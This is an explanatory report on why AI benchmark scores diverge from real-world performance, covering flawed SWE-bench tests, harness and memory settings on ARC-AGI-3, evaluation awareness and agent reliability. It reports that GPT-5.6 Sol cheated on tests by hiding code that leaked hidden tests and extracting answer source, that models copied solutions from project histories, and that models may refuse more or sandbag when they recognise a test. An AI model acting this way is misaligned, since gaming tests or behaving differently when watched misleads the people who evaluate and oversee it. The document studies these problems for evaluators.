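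*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that developers merged 73.5% of a set of AI changes meant to tidy code without altering what it does. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that checks code for errors and poor style. Tests included with a change may give a reviewer little extra assurance. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% had no explicit checks or only weak ones.

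A company's merge rate is a good measure of performance in use only if its reviewers check what the company cares about. METR's maintainers knew they were in a study and could earn a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, so they probably read more carefully than a tired reviewer at a company would.

### Strengthening the tests

Yu and colleagues tried to reduce false passes by adding tests to SWE-bench Verified. Their method has two stages:

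1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the original human fix and its tests, and writes more tests. It loosens any that demand details peculiar to the human fix, then adds tests for relevant code that the existing ones never run.
2. GPT-5 writes variants of the human fix that are subtly wrong but still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each variant really is wrong. GPT-5 then writes tests to catch the wrong ones and relaxes any test that rejects a variant the models consider equivalent to the human fix.

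Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading systems. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, about 20%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth, and the average system lost 14.6 points. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which typically handled the main case but overlooked unusual ones.

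The method also created false failures. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 where the new tests depended on details of the human fix, so a valid alternative could fail. Earlier filtering by GPT-5 and the voting models had not removed these tests. The researchers corrected them by hand before calculating the main results. If you drop the 53 tasks instead, the new tests reject 1,683 patches and the average fall is 11.2 points. Almost a quarter of the rejections in the main results therefore come from those 53 tasks.

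The new tests were faulty for 53 of the 500 tasks, or 10.6%. Yu and colleagues call this a false-negative rate, but Wu and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure the share of valid patches rejected. Nobody has measured how many of the 2,184 rejections were mistakes.

It is hard to measure how many passing patches are incorrect, because an issue often doesn't specify the correct behaviour. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier method, PatchDiff, that runs an AI patch and the human fix on the same inputs and compares the results. It found suspicious differences in 260 of 877 passing patches. Researchers examined 77 of those patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

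Adding tests can lower a score but never raise it, since any patch that passes the larger set also passes the original one. The method removes false passes but leaves every false failure in place. The top system's true rate of correct patches could therefore be higher than 62.2%, so that score is not an estimate of it.

### Tests that reject correct patches

To look for the false failures, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious defects in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. In one such task, from the mathematics package SymPy, the original fix dealt with three issues and the hidden tests check all three, but the task description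 covers only one.

OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for a model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. A model that solved all the others but couldn't guess what these tests required would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

A model can meet a test's unstated requirements if the answers were in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the version of Django that had introduced it. Memorised answers turn false failures into passes without making the model better at fixing new bugs.

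OpenAI's result doesn't necessarily contradict METR's, where the tests rejected a valid patch on only one issue in 27. A test that is too strict produces a false failure only when a model writes a correct patch in a form the test doesn't accept, and many failing patches are wrong. METR also didn't choose its 31 patches at random. If false failures are more common than METR found, its 24-point gap is somewhat too large.

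OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, some have descriptions that are misleading or leave out requirements, and some have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes pass.

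The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 points of the top score came from broken ones. Lenient tests and lucky guesses could explain some of this. The Decoder reports, in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, that models were also passing tasks by copying solutions from the projects' stored histories, and that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for this reason.

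OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so an outside check is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the full set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. This is fairly close to OpenAI's estimate, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

### Do newer models write better code?

If newer models wrote cleaner code as well as passing more tests, the scoring part of the gap might shrink by itself. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared two pairs of models on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 tasks and the older Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108. DeepSeek V3.2 also solved 133, compared with 79 for DeepSeek R1.

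A newer model may solve different tasks from an older one, and that difference alone could make its code look better or worse. Sun and colleagues therefore compared code quality only on tasks that both models in a pair had solved, 71 for the Claude pair and 56 for the DeepSeek pair. They used two programs that analyse code without running it. CodeQL looks for security, reliability and maintenance problems, and CodeScene rates how easy the code is to maintain. They also measured the code's processor time and memory use.

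The newer models' patches showed no consistent improvement. CodeQL gave the older and newer models the same result on 66 of the 71 Claude tasks and 52 of the 56 DeepSeek tasks. With so few differences, the statistical test couldn't have reached significance even if all of them had favoured the newer model. On the Claude tasks, the newer model's patches used slightly more processor time (typically 0.05 seconds) and about 2% more memory, which few users would notice.

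These tools may also not measure what maintainers want. The projects had accepted all of the original human fixes, yet CodeQL rated 50.5% of them as making the code worse, compared with 5.3% to 14.8% of the models' patches. METR's maintainers, judging by eye, did see better code quality in Claude 4.5 Sonnet than in Claude 4 Opus. Sun and colleagues also compared models from different product tiers and stopped each attempt at $0.50, so their study can't isolate the effect of a newer generation. Whether the best current models write code that maintainers like better is still unknown.

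### What to do with a model that cheats

A model can pass a test without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another case, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

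Somebody has to decide how to mark such attempts. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which it solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester throws those four attempts away. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice made an enormous difference:

| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
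|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Discarding the attempts left no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Based on other benchmark results that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, METR believed that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art in software and research. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post, but reports that it didn't change any of its conclusions as a result.

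Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The most generous rule would put it far ahead of both.

For a buyer, counting cheating as failure is usually right, because a patch that passes the tests only by cheating is worthless. For someone assessing dangerous capabilities, the same rule could make a model look weaker than it is, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR adds that the wording of the prompt and the task can affect how often a model cheats, so testers should report the rate of cheating alongside the score. In its 2025 study, METR instead excluded the runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the human solution on GitHub.

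### Marking by models and by experts

When tests can't capture what users want, the remaining choices are to ask people or another model. Asking people is expensive because it can take many expert reviews. OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified took at least 828, and its audit of SWE-bench Pro took about 1,430, with five engineers looking at each of 286 suspicious tasks. By contrast, Yu and colleagues' largely automatic method cost $4.98 per strengthened task, though people still had to inspect the results.

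Experts don't always agree with each other either. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers judging each patch. All five agreed on only 118 patches, or 62%. These developers weren't maintainers of the projects, but in METR's study, maintainers rejected a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had accepted. Any marker designed to match a single expert's judgments will reproduce some of this inconsistency.

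OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro directly compares models' judgements with those of expert engineers, but both were judging tasks and tests rather than marking patches. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. OpenAI classed 200 tasks as broken this way, while the engineers classed 249. The two reviews overlapped on the type of defect in 74% of the cases that the agents had flagged.

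The agreement may have been weaker than it looks, because the engineers could consult the automatic analysis after forming their own view, and neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The largest disagreement was about lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI regards the agents' review as conservative, but lenient tests are the defects that matter most to a user worried about false passes.

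A model that checks its own work may misunderstand an issue, write a wrong patch, and then write a test that the patch passes. In one study that Wu and colleagues review, 229 of the first patches made with Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed model-written tests, but 50 of those (22%) failed the hidden tests. After the system revised its patches in response to the model-written tests, 251 passed them, but 64 of those (25%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, the share that failed the hidden tests rose from 33% to 36%.

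Model judges also tend to favour longer answers and answers in their own style. When comparing two answers, they tend to favour the one in a particular position, which testers can control for by running each comparison in both orders. The biases towards length and style are harder to remove, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

A company choosing a coding model already employs the reviewers whose judgment matters. It could have them judge a few dozen patches without knowing who wrote them, including some human patches that the company has already accepted. It could then use their decisions to correct the automatic marks on the remaining patches.

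## The system tested and the system deployed

A company that asks its reviewers to judge a few dozen patches should produce those patches with the system it plans to use. The set-up should match as well as the model, because a different set-up can change how well the model performs.

### What can differ around the same model

- The prompt can leave out an instruction that the model needs, or demand a form of answer that it handles badly.
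- Tools, such as a search engine or a place to run code, let a model look things up and do exact calculations. A cluttered set of tools can also lead it to pick the wrong one.
- Memory management determines what the model can still see during a long job. A model can read only so much text at once, so the software has to drop or summarise the rest.
- Extra attempts help if somebody, or some program, can pick out a good one.
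- A larger computing budget lets the model reason for longer. A low limit can cut off its answer halfway.
- Safety filters can block harmless requests. A biologist who uses the filtered product may get fewer answers than a tester who had the filters switched off.
- Numerical precision is the number of digits that the computer keeps for each of the model's weights, the values it learned in training. Lower precision saves memory but can make the answers slightly worse.
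- Providers that host the same open model can choose different precision, length limits and default settings, and can change them later.

In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) tested seven models on four benchmarks, using three styles of prompt: a plain question, a request to reason step by step, and the same request with worked examples. The models' ranking changed with the style, so a buyer can't correct for the prompt by subtracting the same number of points from every score. Some of Phi-4-Reasoning's apparent failures at mathematics happened because the marking software couldn't find a final answer in its output. Manik and Wang also found that their first version of one benchmark, TruthfulQA, listed the correct answer first in all 500 questions. This would raise the score of any model that tends to choose the first option, so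 they shuffled the options and ran the benchmark again.

Tables that gather scores from many sources often mix set-ups. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 38 benchmarks on a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and note that the results they took from outside sources generally don't use the same scaffold for different models.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, infer the goal and plan an efficient series of actions (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The score compares how many actions the model took with how many people needed, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the model finished 60% of the games.

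In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, ran OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra in two set-ups and published both results on launch day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with what it calls the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The two harnesses differ in what they preserve as a game goes on. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets long, it uses *compaction*, which means summarising the earlier part. ARC Prize tested each harness at six levels of reasoning effort (costs here are rounded to the nearest $1,000):

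| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
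| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline figures come from different effort levels, max for the 62.7% and high for the 99.9%. With effort held equal, the Provider Adapter adds 35.9 points at max and 45.1 at high. It also cost less at every level. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

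Effort and memory interact here. Raising the effort from low to max added 45.2 points with the Standard harness but only 0.6 with the Provider Adapter, where the score was already close to the maximum. The smaller differences are weak evidence, because ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run without averaging. In the Standard column, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort, an oddity that a repeat run might remove.

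ARC Prize says that the Standard harness shows how models compare when they all get the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its own developer designed for it. It now reports both scores, with labels. A firm that builds on OpenAI's own interface can switch on the same features, so the Provider Adapter score comes from a set-up closer to its own. A firm that wants to swap models freely behind one generic program may end up closer to the Standard set-up.

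Neither figure provides much evidence about performance in office work. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence).

Reports of these scores soon stopped saying which harness was used. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. The improvement is still very large, but about 37 of the 92 points in the popular comparison came from changing the set-up. Using the Provider Adapter, ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes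 an ARC Prize statement that gives the 96% but doesn't name the harness.

### Scores that are too low

OpenAI had complained about the generic harness two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why OpenAI's staff found GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzling. When they read its games, they found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

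OpenAI changed both settings to match those in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

This is *under-elicitation*, because the test did not draw out performance that ordinary customers were already getting from the product. If people had used Codex to play those games, the score would have been 13.3% and performance in use about 38.3%, a gap of −25 points. OpenAI ran this test itself and had reason to want a higher score. Still, ARC Prize's later results for Astra show the same pattern.

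François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to harnesses built for the benchmark, but not to general settings that every customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different providers makes the comparison less equal, but thinks this is acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. No choice is fully neutral, because a harness that discards reasoning applies the same rule to every model but hurts the performance of a model trained to keep its reasoning more.

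The claim in The Decoder's headline also needs some care, because Sol's 38.3% is for the public games. The 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) is a verified score, which ARC Prize obtains on games it doesn't publish. Sol's scores in the official harness, 13.3% and 7.8%, show how much the choice of games can matter.

More elaborate software can raise scores further. NVIDIA reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the comparison is fair only if both runs used the same games. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code while it played. In one maze game, Astra wrote a route finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats results like these as the joint performance of the model and its tools,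 since the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

Developers can also elicit higher scores with settings that customers can't buy. TNW reports that OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on ExploitBench, a test of cyber skills, from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a level of reasoning that OpenAI doesn't sell for that model, so it overstates the performance customers can get.

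### The Capability Frontier

In the subtitle of *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) make the far bigger claim that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. They asked 21 models questions from 16 benchmarks, ten times each, and calculated how well a user could do by always choosing the best model and answer.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average cut in errors | Average cost |
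|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model for each benchmark | 82.4% | – | $0.17 |
| Best model for each question | 88.8% | 54% | $0.08 |
| One answer from all 21 models, keeping a right one | 91.7% | 66% | $0.93 |
| Ten answers from all 21 models, keeping a right one | 95.2% | 82% | $9.34 |

The 82% is the average reduction in errors across 16 benchmarks, which Fowler and colleagues calculate for each benchmark before averaging. If you average the error rates first, errors fall from 17.6% to 4.8%, a reduction of 73%. Average accuracy rises by 12.8 points, from 82.4% to 95.2%.

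They also describe the 82% as a comparison at matched cost, but the average cost in their table rises 55-fold. The 54% cut does come at a lower average cost, because cheap models can answer many of the questions.

All three improvements depend on perfect selection. The 54% requires knowing in advance which model is most likely to get each question right. The other two require a judge that recognises a right answer every time, at no cost. Fowler and colleagues state these assumptions plainly and say that the frontier isn't itself a way to deploy models. But elsewhere in the paper they describe the gains as achievable today with straightforward methods, which the experiment doesn't show.

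Multiple-choice questions make the problem obvious. On GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, one answer from each of the 21 models always included a right one, so the method scores 100%. But each question has four options. Twenty-one people guessing at random would include the right answer

1 − (3/4)²¹ = 99.8%

of the time, and nobody would say that the group knew the science. The hard part is telling which of them is right.

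A real system's accuracy is roughly c × r, where c is the share of questions with a correct answer among the candidates and r is the share of those questions on which the selector picks a correct one. With c at 95.2%, r must reach about 87% for the system to match the best single model's 82.4%, at 55 times the cost. That rate is more realistic in programming, where software can test each candidate, but maintainers in METR's study rejected about half of the patches that had passed such tests.

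Fowler and colleagues do correct an error in earlier work of this kind. If you pick the model with the highest score on each question, you will tend to pick models that got lucky. When the models are really equally good, the exaggeration is approximately

σ √(2 ln L / G)

where L is the number of models, G is the number of answers from each, and σ measures how much a model's results vary from one answer to the next. The correction lowers the average accuracy of choosing a model for each question from 89.4% to 88.8%. It is itself an extrapolation from ten answers per model, and in their simulations the bias followed a simple formula only from about 50.

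Manik and Wang tried a cruder form of selection, in which the user picks the best model for each kind of task. They found only modest room for improvement over the best fixed choice. Their models and tests were different, so this doesn't refute the larger estimate, but their method is closer to something a company could do.

*The Capability Frontier* lists Martian as an affiliation for all 11 authors. A company that sells software for choosing between models would benefit from a large estimate of what choosing can achieve, so an independent test with a real selector would be more useful than another calculation that assumes a perfect one. The paper does show that models make different mistakes, and that a second model can often answer questions that the first couldn't.

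### Letting ordinary software do part of the job

In a particle physics benchmark, a simpler change to the set-up produced a larger measured gain. *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) tested whether language models can prepare instructions for programs that simulate particle collisions. These programs require exact notation. One accepts "t~" for an antitop quark but rejects "tbar", which means the same thing to a physicist.

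The researchers gave the same five requests in two forms to 42 deployments, each a model served in a particular way. In one form, the model had to write the program's own commands. In the other, it filled in named fields, such as the beam energy, and ordinary software turned them into commands. The deployments passed 21 of 210 attempts when the model wrote commands and 159 of 210 when it filled in fields.

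The marking favoured the fields, because it ignored extra text around them but failed commands with extra text. Singh and Vempati checked 85 of the pairs using the same rules for both formats. Commands passed 11 times and fields 72 times when they ignored extra text, and 2 and 20 times when they did not. The advantage is therefore real, though its size depends on the marking. Part of the gain may also come from the field version spelling out which information the model had to supply.

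Results from a companion system suggest that the surrounding checks matter more than the form. When four models wrote commands directly, 2 of 61 attempts passed. When they filled in fields instead, 8 passed. When the software also took the user's stated values directly from the request and validated the result, 52 passed.

A physicist who saw only the results from the first form of this test would conclude that most of these models were useless for the job, but some of them would do it well in a laboratory that had built the right software around them.

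### One model served two ways

Singh and Vempati also tested one model, Llama 3.3 70B, both on their own workstation and through a hosted service, GitHub Models. On the 28 main tasks, the local copy passed 14 and the hosted copy passed 16. Their average scores, which give partial credit, were 0.782 and 0.812.

The hosted copy could plausibly be better for two reasons. The local models generally ran at about four bits of precision per weight. They also used their default sampling settings, while the hosted models ran at temperature zero, which makes the output as predictable as possible. A buyer might well attribute the gap between 50% and 57% to running the model in-house.

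But the researchers then ran the local copy five more times. It passed between 13 and 16 tasks, a range that includes the hosted result. For the ten local models they reran, the number of passes varied from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.94 tasks. If hosted models vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.3 tasks, so a two-task difference is not unusual.

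The average scores make a real difference slightly more plausible, because the hosted copy's 0.812 is above all five local repeats, which ranged from 0.770 to 0.796. But the hosted score comes from a single run, so it may be due to luck. Twenty-eight tasks are also too few to rule out a small loss from lower precision. Finding out whether the provider affects scores would take several runs of both the hosted and local copies, and preferably more tasks.

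### When the model recognises the test

Even if a tester matches every setting, the test can still differ from use because the model may be able to tell that it is a test. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it.

There are three main ways to measure recognition. One is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and count how often the model mentions being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training.

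These rates depend heavily on the model and the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of how models respond to hints about preferred answers, found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of its 15 models. Written remarks also give only a minimum for how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

The second way is to look inside the model with a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes could separate test prompts from real ones better than chance in all six models studied. Probes work without any written remark from the model, but outsiders can't use them on a model whose weights are private.

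Li and colleagues used the third way, which is to ask. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and showed them to 12 models with yes-or-no questions about where each one came from. A transcript's score is the share of questions on which the model's answer pointed to a test:

P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

where each v is 1 for "test" and 0 for "real use", and K is the number of questions. They then calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, newer models did better than older ones.

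The result of this measurement also depends on how it is set up. Questions that worked well with one model worked badly with another, so Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best questions for each model. Every model, whichever company made it, rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so a collection with many Claude conversations could make models look better at spotting tests. The researchers recommend using real conversations from the same model family as the model under test, and they propose a statistical correction for when there are none.

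An AUROC of 0.89 also doesn't mean a model can reliably pick out tests during ordinary work. Suppose it flags 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations, which is typical of an AUROC of about 0.88. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, only 0.4% of the flagged conversations are tests. If the model's refusal rate rises by 10 percentage points whenever it suspects a test, it will refuse 8 points more often in tests and, because of false alarms, 2 points more often in real use. The test therefore overstates the model's refusal rate in real use by 6 points.

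### Effects on behaviour and on capability scores

The strongest evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test comes from safety testing. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), several studies have found that models refuse more, and get better safety scores, when they remark that they are being tested. This correlation may arise because the most blatantly harmful requests prompt both the remark and the refusal. But when other researchers changed a model's internal representation of being tested, its compliance with harmful requests also changed, which points to a causal effect.

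However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked on the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, reports that detecting a test, behaving differently in it and being open to outside control of that behaviour can diverge substantially. A high recognition score is therefore a reason to check whether behaviour changes, but doesn't by itself show that it does. At least one outside evaluator, mentioned in *A Calibrated Instrument*, declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

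There is much less evidence that recognising a test affects capability scores. In principle, recognition could raise or lower a score. Li and colleagues mention *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms, and cheating, where it exploits the knowledge that the task is a test. Sandbagging would make a dangerous model look safe, while cheating would make a product look better than it is. In a rare case that Anthropic reported, recognising the test helped Claude Opus 4.6 succeed on 2 of the 1,266 problems in BrowseComp, a test of web research, which accounts for less than 0.2 percentage points of its score.

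Evaluation awareness probably matters much less to a buyer comparing coding scores than the memory settings that tripled Sol's score, because a model that recognises a programming exercise will usually still do it. It matters more to people who test how a model behaves when nobody is checking, since a test the model recognises can't reproduce that condition.

### Tests built from real usage

One remedy is to build tests out of real conversations. Li and colleagues describe a method from Williams and colleagues (2025) in which the tester takes a conversation between a user and an older model, removes the model's last reply, and has the new model write one. The user's requests keep their typos and missing details, which makes the tasks realistic and harder to recognise as a test.

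The older model's earlier replies also remain in the conversation and can make it look like a test. Li and colleagues regenerated more of the ending, up to nine messages, but the identity of the original model still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation in how test-like the conversations looked. This share did not fall steadily as they replaced more messages. Starting from conversations with a model of the same family reduces the problem.

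The method is also limited because the user in the record was answering the old model, so nobody knows what they would have said to the new one. The test can show whether the new model's next message is better, but not whether the user would have noticed a mistake in it, supplied the missing detail or given up.

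## Average success compared with dependable success

An average success rate doesn't show how failures are distributed, even when a company tests the system it plans to deploy on its own past requests. A model that checks 90% of expense reports correctly may always handle nine kinds of report correctly and always fail on the tenth. Or it may have a one-in-ten chance of failing on any report, including one it checked correctly yesterday.

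### Success at least once and success every time

You can tell these cases apart by running each task several times. *One-of-k* success is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts, and *all-of-k* success is the share that it solves every time. Researchers write them as pass@k and pass^k, which are easy to mix up. If the chance of success on a task is p and the attempts are independent, then for that task

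one-of-k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

all-of-k = p^k

and the result for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. With eight attempts, the two models that average 90% look like this:

| Model | One attempt | At least one of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| Always solves nine tasks in ten, never the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Raising the average score to the power k gives the correct all-of-k figure only if every task has the same chance of success. If tasks differ but attempts at the same task are independent, the true figure lies between that estimate and the average, so here between 43% and 90%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds that repeated runs are often not independent.

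Real models tend to fall in between. An early example is from tau-bench, a 2024 test in which an agent deals with simulated customers and a company's database. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o solved 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o was dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

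METR reports a similar mixture for GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it solved that last group half the time, its average would be 50%, and it would solve about 34% of all the tasks in eight out of eight attempts. A model with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average but would solve only 0.4% of the tasks in all eight attempts.

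One-of-k suits work where answers are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs that software can verify. It also suits assessments of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can keep trying and may need only one success. All-of-k suits a bank whose agent will answer the same refund request thousands of times without human review. The plain average is enough for a person who checks every output and loses about the same amount of time on each failure.

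If 1,000 customers each make one request, each model in the table fails on about 100 requests, but the remedies differ. For the model that always fails on one kind of request, the company can have a person handle those requests. With the erratic model, a second attempt would fix nine failures in ten, provided that somebody notices them.

Companies should also look at individual tasks when they change models. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that all-of-k is still an aggregate, so it doesn't show how reliability changed on each task. A new version could match the old one's all-of-k score and still fail at a task the old one completed every time. The paper therefore compares repeated runs task by task.

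### Are newer agents more dependable?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times. The tests used the 26 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors, and 165 tasks from GAIA that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps.

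For each task, they measured consistency as

(2r − 1)²

where r is the share of the five runs that succeeded. The result is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Consistency was modest at best for every model, and newer models were not reliably better on both benchmarks. This happened even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, to keep the output predictable.

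Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task. The measure may also be part of the reason, since a weak model gets a perfect consistency score for failing the same task five times.

Overall reliability improved only a little in two years (moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA), although accuracy rose much more. The overall reliability score deliberately leaves out accuracy, so users may see considerably fewer failures than they did two years ago. The score averages consistency, robustness (whether accuracy holds up when tools fail or somebody rewords the request) and predictability (whether the model's stated confidence matches its results). A third of the consistency score depends on whether the agent takes similar steps each time, which may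 matter to an auditor but probably not to a customer who wants a refund.

The separate measures are more useful than the total. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. Newer models' confidence was closer to their success rate, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better than older ones at giving their right answers higher confidence than their wrong ones.

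A model's ability to tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong matters a great deal to a company that wants to automate part of its work. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 requests right, and the 20 it is least confident about include 8 of its 10 failures. If people handle those 20, the model gets 78 of the remaining 80 right, or 97.5%. If its confidence were unrelated to whether it is right, handing over 20 requests would leave its expected success rate on the rest at 90%.

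Rabanser and colleagues used one agent program per benchmark and only 26 airline tasks. Five runs are also too few to show that a model is dependable on a given task, because a model with a 90% chance of success on each run will pass all five 59% of the time.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

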